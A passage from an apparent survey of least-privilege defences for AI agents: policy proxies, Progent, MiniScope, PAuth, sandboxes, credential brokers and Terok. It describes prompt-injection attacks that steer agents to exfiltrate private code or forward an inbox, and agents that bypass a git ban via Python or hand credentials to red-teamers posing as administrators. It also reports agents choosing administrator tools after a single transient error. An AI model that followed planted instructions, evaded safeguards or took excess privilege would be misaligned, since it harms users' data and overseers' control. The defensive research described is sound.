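The first two columns probably overstate the everyday risk. Every task was an attack, the models were small, and the test forced them to pick a tool, so they couldn't decline. The zeros don't measure the models' behaviour, because the proxy blocks forbidden tools whatever the model tries to call. The advantage of a proxy is that its protection doesn't depend on the model or on how persuasive the attacker is.

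The proxy took about 1.5 milliseconds for a typical request on a single machine, negligible next to the time a model takes to reply. In a separate test of harmless requests, where the models were free to decline, Uppala found that Llama's success rate was 77.9% with the prompt alone and 82.1% with the proxy. Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%, although the proxy never refused a permitted call.

### Who writes the policy

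An agent's developer knows which tools are dangerous in general, but not what a particular user will ask for. An administrator can set rules for a whole organisation. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without its own managed identity and narrow, role-based permissions may access sensitive data it was never meant to have. Roles are easy to audit, but they grant the permissions for a job, when the agent needs only those for its current task. If an administrator caps payments at $500 and a user asks the agent to pay $100, the cap alone would let the agent pay $499.

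The user knows the task best but will tire of approving every step. A model can instead write a new policy for each request, though it may get the policy wrong. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the least permission for a set of tasks. Commercial models reached 70–83% optimality, and open-source models only 20–34%.

These sources of policy work better together than alone. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a ceiling based on the agent's role, a classifier that identifies the current task, and a list of forbidden combinations. If the classifier misjudges the task, the agent still can't exceed the ceiling.

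### Progent: a model drafts the rules and a solver checks them

Progent (Shi, He et al., 2025) blocks any tool call that no rule in its policy allows. A model can write this policy but cannot widen it unnoticed. The rules cover both tool names and arguments.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever is in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes a wider policy that includes reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model proposes a narrower policy that allows posts only to that name. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The model may follow this instruction and propose adding permission to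 send email.

Progent treats the narrower policy differently from the wider ones. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

`A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`

When a new policy is proposed, Progent checks whether it allows anything the old one didn't. It does this for every possible tool-call argument, using an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold together. A proposal that removes nine permissions and adds one fails this check and needs approval. For example, a developer who wants an agent to fix a failing build could start it with access to one repository, and Progent would require approval before adding access to a shared library.

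Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent mainly with OpenAI's older GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, another public test, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks on both tests as it did without Progent. Attacks written to fool the policy writer succeeded only slightly more often.

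In these tests, however, the software approved every widening of the policy automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results show how well the model writes policies, but they provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee, which depends on a person who sometimes refuses to widen the policy. Even a fixed policy, written once from the user's request, cut the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every widening, no attacks succeeded.

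The overhead is extra model calls and some approvals. The approvals seem manageable, since only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo widened permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and that a malicious tool result could cause Progent to loosen its limits. The solver addresses the second problem if the approver is careful, but it can't detect whether the first policy was too broad.

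Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. Shi, He and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer a travel agent towards a different, legitimate hotel, because booking a hotel was part of the task.

### MiniScope: finding the smallest set of permissions

MiniScope limits an agent's permissions using OAuth, the standard that lets one application use a person's account on another without learning the password. OAuth divides access into scopes, which are named bundles of permissions such as reading email. MiniScope treats a scope that covers more tools as broader. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope uses an optimisation program, rather than a model's judgement of what is safe, to find the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan. The user approves any missing scopes, much as they would approve an app's permissions on a phone, and MiniScope keeps the credentials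 away from the agent.

A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope picks a set by assigning costs to permissions, without any discussion of whether the best set is unique. Suppose the developer's agent could diagnose a fault by reading either the code of one repository or the build logs of two. Neither permission includes the other, so someone has to decide which is worse to grant.

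Zhu and colleagues generated artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. They measured how small the permission sets were, how much time MiniScope added, and how often it interrupted the user. They did not measure attack success or task completion. MiniScope added at most about 7% to the running time. Having a model choose the permissions instead would have cost an extra $0.063 per request. Over three simulated months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate was between 18% and 60%, depending on the type of user.

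Limiting permissions to the task guarantees that every call falls within a scope the user has granted. This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because permission to send email includes permission to email an attacker.

### PAuth: checking the whole operation

An OAuth scope can allow transfers, but it can't allow only a transfer of $100 to Bob. Finer scopes wouldn't solve the problem, because the right amount may depend on something the agent has to look up. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to close this gap.

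In the PAuth system, the user signs the text of the task, and each server involved uses its own model to translate the text into the calls it should expect. Suppose the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Chase works out that it should expect a transfer to Citi for a quarter of the balance. When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 with a signature that also records where the number came from. Chase checks the signature, computes $300, and accepts a transfer of exactly that amount. If a hijacked agent tries to send $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

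The test used 100 tasks, mostly adapted from AgentDojo, and 634 calls that deviated from them by changing an amount, choosing the wrong tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and referred them to the user. It let 71 of the original tasks through without asking the user. The other 29 were vague or referred to something like a file, and after Sharma and colleagues rewrote them, all 100 went through. The test measures whether PAuth allows the right calls, not whether an agent would find them. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, and every server has to do its own translation.

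PAuth moves trust from the agent to the servers and the user. The servers' models must translate the task correctly, each server must report its own data truthfully, and the user must read each task carefully before signing. Every server involved also receives the full text of the task.

PAuth would suit the developer's issue summary well, because anyone can work out the expected call from the request. It would not suit the build fix, because no server can compute in advance what code the agent should write. PAuth represents model-generated text with a placeholder that no actual value matches, so GitHub would have to ask the developer about each write.

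### Risk-aware causal gating: hiding tools until the task needs them

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) addresses the first of the five levels. Its method, risk-aware causal gating, hides a risky tool until it is both necessary for the task and authorised. For example, an email agent wouldn't see `send_email` until the system had recorded that the recipient was confirmed.

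Each tool has a list of facts it requires, R, and a list of authorisation facts, α. If s is the set of facts established so far, a risky tool can appear only when

`R ⊆ s and α ⊆ s`

The tool must also be on the lowest-scoring path to the goal. A path's score is its total cost plus λ times its total risk, where a low-risk tool counts as 0, a medium-risk tool as 1 and a high-risk tool as 4. A higher λ makes the system take a longer path to avoid a dangerous tool.

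Iyer and Babu wrote their own test, with 182 simulated tasks and 240 attacks. Their simulated agent obeyed any planted instruction if it could see the necessary tool. With every tool visible, all the attacks succeeded. Showing only the tools needed for the next step reduced the success rate to 25%, and adding the authorisation check reduced it to zero. The agent still completed every task at the recommended λ of 2, but it failed 11% of them when λ was 0.5. Seven real models showed the same fall from 25% to zero. Adding the authorisation check used about 17% more tokens (the units of text that models process) than only limiting the visible tools.

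The zero success rate follows almost by definition, since an agent can't call a tool that the harness has withheld. The harder question is whether an attacker can falsely establish authorisation. When Iyer and Babu let the planted text set the authorisation facts, attacks again succeeded 25% of the time. In one questionable case in their own test, reading an email can establish approval to delete it. They assume that such facts come from verified information and not from the email's text, but a real system would have to ensure this for every tool. They also acknowledge that they haven't tried the method on anyone else's benchmark.

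### Limits on combinations

Checks on individual calls can miss the danger of reading private code and then posting in public. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with this by looking at a whole session. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
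- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

According to Blockchain.News's *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. The developer's agent could therefore read public issues and post a public summary, as long as it had no access to private code in the same session.

A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of Meta's text, labels every pair of properties "safe", which seems too generous. An agent that reads issues filed by strangers and can write to a public repository may have no access to private data, but a planted instruction could still get it to add malicious code that other people install. The rule also does little to prevent an agent from deleting something by mistake.

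Some systems refine this kind of limit by tracking where data has been. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control. Under this approach, central rules bind every agent, whatever its user or another agent tells it. SEAgent labels each agent, tool and database, then tracks the information that passes between them, including messages between agents. A rule can allow a particular path, block it or have the system ask the user.

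Ji and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded on benchmarks including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and that the protected agent completed as many tasks as an unprotected one. In their tests, IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates each application, lost up to 34% of its task success. The researchers assume that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them to, so the results don't cover an agent's own mistakes.

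CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the plan from the data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of the system, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

Suppose the developer asks the agent to find a contributor's email address in an issue and send them the release notes. The first model plans the search and the email. The second model reads the issue and extracts the address. An instruction hidden in the issue can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never sees the issue. The instruction could still get the second model to return the attacker's address, so CaMeL labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks those labels before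 the email goes out.

Shi, He and colleagues note that CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and affects how well the agent completes tasks. CaMeL's plans use a limited form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some of Python's features still make it hard to check a plan before running it. Planning first also seems a poor fit for some work. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is in Alice's email, no model can write the full plan without the email's contents. The build fix has the same problem, because each step depends on the last error message.

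### Permissions that expire

A permission that is appropriate at one point can be excessive later. For example, an agent might properly use write access to fix a build, then still have that access when it reads a malicious issue. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call from giving the agent only the permissions it needs for as long as it needs them. The Model Context Protocol recommends that agents start with minimal scopes and request more when necessary, but a system that adds permissions without removing any will end up with too many.

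A lease gives each permission an end time. GitHub, for example, can already issue registered applications tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and operations. If an agent finishes its task in ten minutes, its token stays valid for another fifty unless something revokes it early.

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, which combines leases with a budget and shows the agent how much of the budget each permission uses. The parameters are illustrative, and the results come from a short simulation, not an experiment with real agents.

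Their agent has three limits. Its baseline is the set of permissions it holds at rest, such as reading issues in two public repositories. Its envelope is the most it can request unless its owner changes the policy, such as reading and writing code in all 50 repositories. Its ceiling defines what it must never hold, however much budget it has left. In the simulation, the ceiling rules out deleting repositories, changing their administrative settings, and having all three properties in Meta's rule.

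Everything above the baseline comes as a lease from an issuer, a trusted program outside the model. More powerful permissions have shorter leases, so the agent can hold read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20. It pays for each minute at the rate

`ρ = s × Σ(h × w)`

The sum covers every permission the agent holds above its baseline. The weight w is again 1 for reading and 3 for writing. The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the fraction of the combination already present, then

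`s = 1 / (1 − φ)`

The value of s is 1.5 when one of the three properties in Meta's rule applies and 3 when two apply. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made other requests recently, so requests made in a burst are weighted more heavily.

The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units per minute. When it reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all permissions above the baseline. The agent can return a permission early so that it stops drawing on the budget.

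### The build fix and the attack

In the first simulated task, the agent fixes a failing build in a public repository. It has already read public issues, so the session includes untrusted input and s is 1.5. The agent requests read access to the code, at a rate of 1.5 units per minute, and spends six minutes diagnosing the fault. It then requests write access. The ability to change a public repository is another of the three properties, so s rises to 3, and the total rate becomes about 14 units per minute. The agent finishes six minutes later and gives up both permissions.

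The total for the task is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. A fixed 20-minute grant of read and write access would have totaled 20 × 12 = 240 units, and the agent would have held write access more than three times as long. Much of the reduction comes from stopping on time, since taking both permissions at the start and releasing them after 12 minutes would have totaled 144 units. Reading before writing removes the other 51 units.

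The second task is an attack. While summarising issues in another public repository, the agent finds a planted instruction to collect the developer's private code and publish it. It starts requesting read access to one private repository per minute. Each request makes the budget run down faster, from 3.5 units per minute after the first repository to 49.3 after the eighth, and the budget can't support a ninth. The issuer combines the agent's further requests into a single question, which shows the owner that the agent is asking for 22 private repositories to summarise issues. About 18 minutes after the first request, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight.

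The agent also tries to open a public pull request, and the ceiling blocks it. The ceiling blocks a second attempt after the agent loses access to the private code, because the session's properties are "sticky". The code may still be in the model's context, so the issuer continues to count it. The budget limits only how many repositories the agent can read and for how long, so the ceiling would block publication even if the budget were unlimited.

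### Exposure and harm

Parkinson and colleagues prove a limit on how much extra access an agent can hold over a period. If e is the total weight of its permissions above the baseline, then between times t₀ and t₁

`∫ e dt ≤ b + r(t₁ − t₀) + Δ`

Here b is the budget at the start, r is the refill rate, and Δ is any extra budget the owner approves. For the 18 minutes of the attack, the limit is 600 + 5 × 18 = 690. One unit of this total is read access to one repository for one minute. The agent used about 116 units, because the multipliers made its access use up more of the budget than the minimum rate in the formula.

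The issuer enforces the limit, so it holds even if the model ignores the prices. It is an open question whether agents would choose lower-priced permissions when they can see the prices. An agent compromised by prompt injection could spend the whole budget and block legitimate work.

The total of 116 repository-minutes measures exposure, not harm. The agent had access to each of the eight repositories for at least 11 minutes, long enough to copy all of the code. A smaller budget would have given it access to fewer repositories, but one of those might still have held the only code worth stealing.

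The ceiling did stop the publication, but it depends on correct labels. If somebody labels a tool as unable to communicate externally when it can, the issuer will let an agent with private code use it. A cautious labeller could mark every doubtful tool as dangerous, but that would block more ordinary work, and the sticky properties already block some. An agent that has read public issues and private code can't contribute to a public repository in that session, even if the developer wants it to move some private code there. The developer would have to approve an exception or use a trusted process to pass on a cleaned-up version.

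Withdrawing a permission takes time. Servers may keep accepting an old token for a while, and a request already under way may finish, so the agent can slightly exceed the limit.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the agent can act only through the issuer. In the simulated attack, each request for a private repository and each attempt to publish went through the issuer. If the agent could also run commands on a machine with open internet access, it could send the eight repositories to the attacker's server without opening a pull request. If the developer had also left a broad GitHub token on that machine, the agent could read all 48 private repositories while the issuer's records showed that it had access to none.

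## Isolating the agent's runtime and its credentials

A tool policy checks each call the model makes through the harness. Most coding agents have a shell, a tool that runs any command the model writes. The policy can check the command, but the program it starts may then open files and network connections without making another tool call. For example, a test script that the policy allows could read a GitHub token with broad permissions left on the developer's machine.

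The script can do this because a command inherits the rights of the account it runs under. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains that without a sandbox, OpenAI's coding agent Codex could do everything its user can do. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide from an open-source project, lists three credentials that a session can pick up from a developer's shell settings: keys for GitHub, Amazon's cloud and the model provider. Any program the model starts can read these keys, even if the model never does. Rules about which tools the agent may use don't remove this inherited access, which is known as ambient authority.

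Banning particular commands doesn't help much. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) mentions reports of agents that were forbidden to use the `git` command and did the same thing from a Python script. A list of permitted commands has a similar weakness. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* points out that coding agents routinely run tests and install packages, and that both execute whatever code the tests or packages contain. An attacker who controls that code can use the agent's permission to run anything. The limits therefore have to apply to every program the agent starts, whatever command started it.

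### File limits and a separate user

An operating system can give a command fewer rights than the person who launched the agent has, and the same limits apply to every program the command starts.

OpenAI's first Windows sandbox for Codex ran commands as the developer's own user but restricted writes. A write succeeded only if both the developer and a special sandbox identity had permission. The sandbox identity could write in the project's folder, except in a few protected places such as the folder where git keeps its history and settings. To block network access, Codex changed the settings that programs normally read before connecting, but a program that opens its own connection can ignore them. Wiesen calls this network protection "advisory" and considered it too risky.

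The Windows firewall could block connections properly, but it couldn't distinguish the agent's copy of Python from the developer's because both ran as the same user. OpenAI therefore added two Windows accounts just for the agent's commands. The firewall blocks all outbound connections from one account and doesn't restrict the other.

A new Windows account can't normally read another user's personal folder. Development tools often need files from there, so OpenAI gave the sandbox accounts permission to read it. A sandboxed command can't change files outside the project, but it may still read a password the developer saved in another folder. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar default. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, sandboxed commands can write only in the working folder but can read the whole computer, except for certain folders. The developer can limit this read access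 by denying access to the home folder and then allowing the one project inside it.

A sandbox may also cover less than operators expect. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but its file-editing tools and any MCP servers run outside it under other controls. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands anyway, though an operator can configure it to fail instead. The agent's own settings need protection too. Anthropic warns that a session able to write to them could add programs that run without a sandbox the next time someone starts Claude Code.

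### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives the agent a separate view of the filesystem that holds only what the operator puts there. With file limits on an ordinary computer, someone instead has to think of everything the agent shouldn't see. The container still shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes the separation stronger.

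NanoClaw, a program that connects agents to chat apps, starts a new container for each session and removes it afterwards. The container has no access to the owner's home folder or login keys. NanoClaw's *Security model* assumes that prompt injection will eventually succeed and examines what a fully compromised agent could still do, which amounts to a blast-radius analysis.

Anything the operator shares with the container is still exposed. If the operator shares the project folder with write access, the agent can damage the project. If the folder contains a forgotten password, the agent can read it. Any kind of sandbox can also fail against a sufficiently capable model.

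Putting the whole agent in one container leaves another gap, because the harness then shares that container with the code the agent writes. Ubl and Arora (2026), in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, note that this code could steal the harness's credentials. They recommend running the harness in one virtual machine and the generated code in another. Their employer, Vercel, sells sandboxes for this purpose, but the reasoning applies whichever product is used. The operator chose the harness and can inspect it, whereas the agent may have just written the code on a stranger's instructions.

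### Network access denied by default

File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic notes that an agent with open network access can send out the files it can read, while an agent with unrestricted file access may be able to alter the system and gain network access. A container with open internet access therefore protects the developer's laptop but does little to protect the private code inside the container.

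The usual recommendation is to deny every outbound connection except those on a short list. This stops the agent from sending code to an attacker's server if it follows a planted instruction, and from downloading a malicious program from an unlisted site. The block has to be enforced where the agent's programs can't bypass it. NanoClaw normally relies on a network setting that programs may ignore, much like OpenAI's first attempt on Windows. NanoClaw also has a stricter mode that forces all of the container's outbound traffic through a gateway, but it is off by default because it breaks some ordinary tools.

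Data can still leave through a permitted destination. If the developer's agent needs github.com, the list has to include it, and an attacker's repository is on the same domain as the developer's. Anthropic warns about this risk for github.com in particular. Its built-in filter checks the destination's name but can't inspect encrypted traffic. An organisation can install its own filter that decrypts and inspects all traffic, but it then has to write rules that distinguish legitimate uploads from leaks.

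The model provider is another permitted destination, unless the model runs on the operator's own hardware. The harness sends the provider every file the agent reads, even when the agent runs in a sandbox.

### What NVIDIA's red team found

A red team attacks systems with permission in order to find their weaknesses. Over six months, NVIDIA's AI red team assessed agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. Four failures kept recurring in the agents it could exploit:

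- The agent had no proper access control, so people other than its intended user could give it instructions.
- Its tools allowed arbitrary code to run.
- Nothing restricted its outbound network connections.
- It could read secrets in plain text.

The most common problem was a lack of access control. Some agents held one person's credentials but took requests from anyone on the internal network. A sandbox doesn't fix this, because anyone who can message the agent can still ask for anything the sandbox permits. Testers often just said they were administrators or were debugging something, and the agents regularly complied.

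Network limits made the attacks harder because the testers had to do everything through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable than connecting directly to its machine. But they still obtained several secrets. Over a series of requests that each seemed reasonable, they persuaded agents to print credentials in the chat. The network controls did not block this because the chat was a permitted way for information to leave.

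NVIDIA doesn't give the number of agents it tested, so its list can't show how common each failure is. NVIDIA also makes one of the sandboxes it recommends. But even as a single case, the chat result shows that blocking the network doesn't protect a secret the agent can read.

### Secrets left in the agent's environment

Operators often give an ordinary program its password through an environment variable, which keeps the password off the disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the operator's own code runs in that environment. But an agent with a shell can list every variable with one command. The red team also found tokens in git repositories, configuration files and command histories. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, reports that an audit of its own agents also found credentials in shell startup files, project folders and configuration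 files that any user of the machine could read.

An agent can leak a secret even when no one is attacking it. Knostic, a security company, reports that its chief executive, Gadi Evron, was working with Claude Code in an isolated test environment when the agent put his key for Google's Gemini models in a test file and uploaded it to a branch of the project on GitHub. Isolation could protect the rest of his computer, but the key was inside the environment and the agent could upload files. Knostic has an interest in the story because it sells a tool meant to catch such leaks, but using a key in a test and saving the work are ordinary steps for an agent.

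*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports another case from a routine code review. A coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the variables on the computer instead and leaked live passwords.

Approval prompts can create new copies of secrets. The security company Lakera found that when a user chooses "allow always" for a command, Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file inside the project. The developer may then publish that file along with the project. Lakera scanned about 46,500 published software packages, and 428 of them included the file. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 33 of those files, or about one in 13, contained live credentials. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask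 Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro later looked at public repositories and found 1,122 secrets in these settings files and another 1,160 in places such as old versions and saved chats.

OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) summarises a finding from GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for secrets, that code changes made with AI assistance leaked secrets at about twice the human rate in 2025. The tools may not have caused the whole difference, since the people who use them may also work on projects with more keys to leak.

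### How a credential broker works

If an agent can't be trusted to keep a secret, the operator can avoid giving it one. A credential broker is a program outside the agent's environment that holds the secret and adds it to the agent's requests. For the developer's issue summary, it would work like this:

1. The agent asks to list the open issues in the documentation repository. Its request contains no token, or only a meaningless placeholder.
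2. The request reaches the broker, which checks that its rules allow the destination. It may also check the type, size and frequency of requests.
3. The broker attaches the GitHub token and forwards the request to GitHub.
4. GitHub checks the token and returns the issues, and the broker passes them to the agent.

*Caging the Agents* puts a broker of this kind in a separate container next to each agent. Anthropic does something similar for Claude Code sessions in its cloud, where a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the owner's GitHub token and the agent gets only a narrower credential.

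The broker has to tie each secret to a fixed destination, or the agent could ask it to send the GitHub token to an attacker's server. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested this on a broker made by their own company, Corvic. Code inside the sandbox made a successful request to GitHub without holding a token. The researchers then sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained a credential. OpenAI's servers rejected a request because it lacked authentication, so the broker hadn't attached the GitHub token there either.

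All 16 of their security checks gave the expected result, but that is a small number, and they didn't test redirects, in which an approved site sends a request on to another address. In one case the broker was set up to put a key in the wrong part of the request. The service refused the request, which kept the key safe but made the connection useless.

A broker prevents the theft of a secret, but the agent can still misuse the access it grants. If the token behind the broker can write to all 50 repositories, a hijacked agent can ask to delete a branch in any of them, and the broker will attach the token each time. Kenney and colleagues scored several threats out of 25, before and after adding the broker. The score for a user pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while that for a connection with too much access fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' own judgements,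 but the smaller drop for excessive access seems right, because hiding a token doesn't reduce what it can do. The developer still needs a scoped token behind the broker.

Preventing token theft is still valuable because a thief can use a stolen token from any computer until it expires or someone revokes it, whereas a hijacked agent can use the broker only while it is running. The developer can end that misuse by stopping the agent. Other damage may outlast the session, since NanoClaw warns that a compromised agent can write instructions into its own memory that affect later sessions.

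A broker also can't hide secrets stored elsewhere. If someone has saved a database password in the repository, the agent will find it when it reads the code.

Some designs narrow what the agent can ask for. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose a broker that grants a specific action instead of general use of a key. Web requests must fit a set format, and the broker itself runs commands on remote machines. Each grant works only in its own session, so a copy can't be reused later. They present a prototype and a plan for evaluating it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) would keep keys in hardware, as passkeys do for passwordless login, and let a person approve individual actions.

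### Terok

Terok is an open-source environment that combines these protections for coding agents. Vyskočil and colleagues built it so that an agent could work for long periods without someone approving each step. They argue that a coding agent is most useful when it can compile the code, read the errors, install what is missing and try again.

They treat the model, any instructions it picks up, and all the code it writes as untrusted. They trust the host computer, its operating system, the container software, and the safeguards that run outside the container. Terok has four of these safeguards:

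- **Container.** Each task gets its own container, where the agent can install software and change anything it likes without affecting the developer's computer. An experimental option uses a small virtual machine instead.
- **Firewall.** Each task has a list of permitted destinations. When the agent tries a new one, the developer gets a notification and can allow or deny it. The firewall also keeps a log.
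- **Git gateway.** The agent works with a copy of the repository on the developer's computer, and can commit, branch and push to that copy freely. The developer checks the result and decides what to forward to GitHub.
- **Credential vault.** A broker outside the container adds keys to the agent's requests. It encrypts the stored keys with the computer's security chip if there is one.

Vyskočil and colleagues first expected the container to be enough by itself, but soon found more problems. One was that the agent's software needs a key to contact its model provider, and a hijacked agent might send that key to someone else. The key therefore has to stay hidden from the program that uses it. In March 2026, attackers who tampered with LiteLLM, a library for connecting to models, tried to steal such keys.

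Unlike file limits and brokers, the git gateway delays the agent's effects. In the build fix, the container would hold a copy of only one of the developer's 50 repositories. A push to the gateway doesn't start an automatic build on GitHub, so the review happens before any build runs there. The developer can also review the finished change as a whole and skip the many small steps that led to it.

However, the agent loses some of what GitHub offers. It can run the tests in its container, but it can't trigger GitHub's own build and learn from the result until the developer forwards the branch. The gateway doesn't yet handle issues or pull requests, so the issue summary would need a separate connection to GitHub through the firewall and the vault.

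Terok's safeguards fail if the agent escapes its container or the host is already compromised, and Vyskočil and colleagues leave both cases out of scope. They also leave out a dishonest model provider, which could read the code in the prompts and send harmful commands to the agent. Terok works with self-hosted models, so a developer can avoid a commercial provider, but not all leading models are available that way.

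Even if those assumptions hold, the agent can still send the project's code to any destination on the firewall's list, and a hijacked agent can run up charges with the model provider through the vault. A malicious package from a permitted source can do the same, because it runs in the same container. Vyskočil and colleagues describe how the design should handle each risk, but they don't report any attacks against it, so there is no measure of how well it works.

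Terok also depends heavily on the developer's review. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that checking the agent's code is "certainly not trivial", especially if the agent is trying to hide something. Once the developer forwards a change to GitHub, the container, firewall and vault have no effect on what that code does.

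## Why agents hold and use more privilege than they need

Agents tend to have more access than their tasks require, even though GitHub offers tokens that work for a single repository and tools such as Terok are free. The developer may give the agent a broad token at the start, the agent may choose a more powerful tool than the job needs, or the developer may approve extra access without much thought.

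### Broad grants at set-up

A broad grant saves the developer from having to replace the token whenever a task involves a different repository. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* gives the same explanation for cloud services, which often request every permission they might use so that nobody has to request more later.

People may give an agent broad access and intend to narrow it later. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, quoted in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), says it is hard to define what a new agent should be able to do, and no one wants to break a workflow that is already useful. He says companies therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes."

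As evidence that least privilege is rare in practice, Parkinson and colleagues cite findings that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions and that 99.8% of about 447,000 GitHub workflows had too much access. Both figures come from real measurements, but not of AI agents.

The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments of organisations using the three largest cloud platforms. More than 60% of the identities, which can be people or programs, had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days, and more than half had access to everything. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions.

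Microsoft doesn't explain how it calculated the average. If it averaged across identities, the inactive ones lower the figure, and the other 40% would have used about 2.5% of their permissions. The figure also depends on how many permissions are available. The three platforms have over 40,000 between them, so an administrator with all of them could use 400 and still be at 1%. When a platform adds a service, that percentage falls even if the administrator does the same work.

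Some unused permissions are still necessary, since an account that restores backups after a disaster may go years without doing so. Microsoft also published the report to promote a product that finds and removes unused permissions. Permiso, another security company, found in 2022 that users and roles used 5.3% of their permissions, according to Dark Reading. The exact figure seems to depend heavily on the method, but both companies found that identities leave the great majority of their permissions unused.

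The GitHub figure comes from Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*. They collected 447,238 workflows, the automated jobs that build, test and publish code, from 213,854 repositories active between 2019 and July 2021. By default, GitHub gave each workflow a token that could write to the repository. Only about 900 workflows, or 0.2%, set their own permissions. Koishybayev and colleagues call the other 99.8% over-privileged.

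They therefore counted workflows that kept the default, without checking whether each one needed to write. Their method also favoured workflows that do write, because they found repositories by looking for changes and comments made by GitHub's workflow account. Developers also had little time to adopt the permissions setting, which GitHub introduced in April 2021, three months before the data ends (GitHub, 2021). The true share of over-privileged workflows was probably still high, since the default token could write to almost everything in a repository, and a workflow that posts comments doesn't need to change the code.

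In February 2023, GitHub (2023) made the default token read-only for new organisations and repositories, calling the old default "too permissive". Existing ones kept their settings. Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, later compared two versions of the same 18,938 workflows from popular projects that predate the change. The share that stated no permissions, and so relied on the default, fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024. This suggests that whoever chooses an agent's default access will, in practice, choose it for most users.

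### The agent's choice of tools

An agent with a broad token decides for itself how much of that access to use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents make that decision, using a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. It has 544 simulated scenarios in eight areas, including coding, databases and healthcare. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Any one of the six is enough to finish the task, so the agent never needs a higher-privilege tool. Two models checked that each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded the unclear cases.

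By design, the first call to each lower-privilege tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the next call to the same tool worked. The higher-privilege tools worked immediately. The agent had up to five turns, so retrying once would have been enough. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before it had tried all three lower-privilege tools.

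In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. A small Qwen model tries the ordinary enrolment tool and is told to retry, but it switches to an administrator tool that skips the normal checks. In another, the same model has to change a setting on a test server, and it picks an administrator override as its first action.

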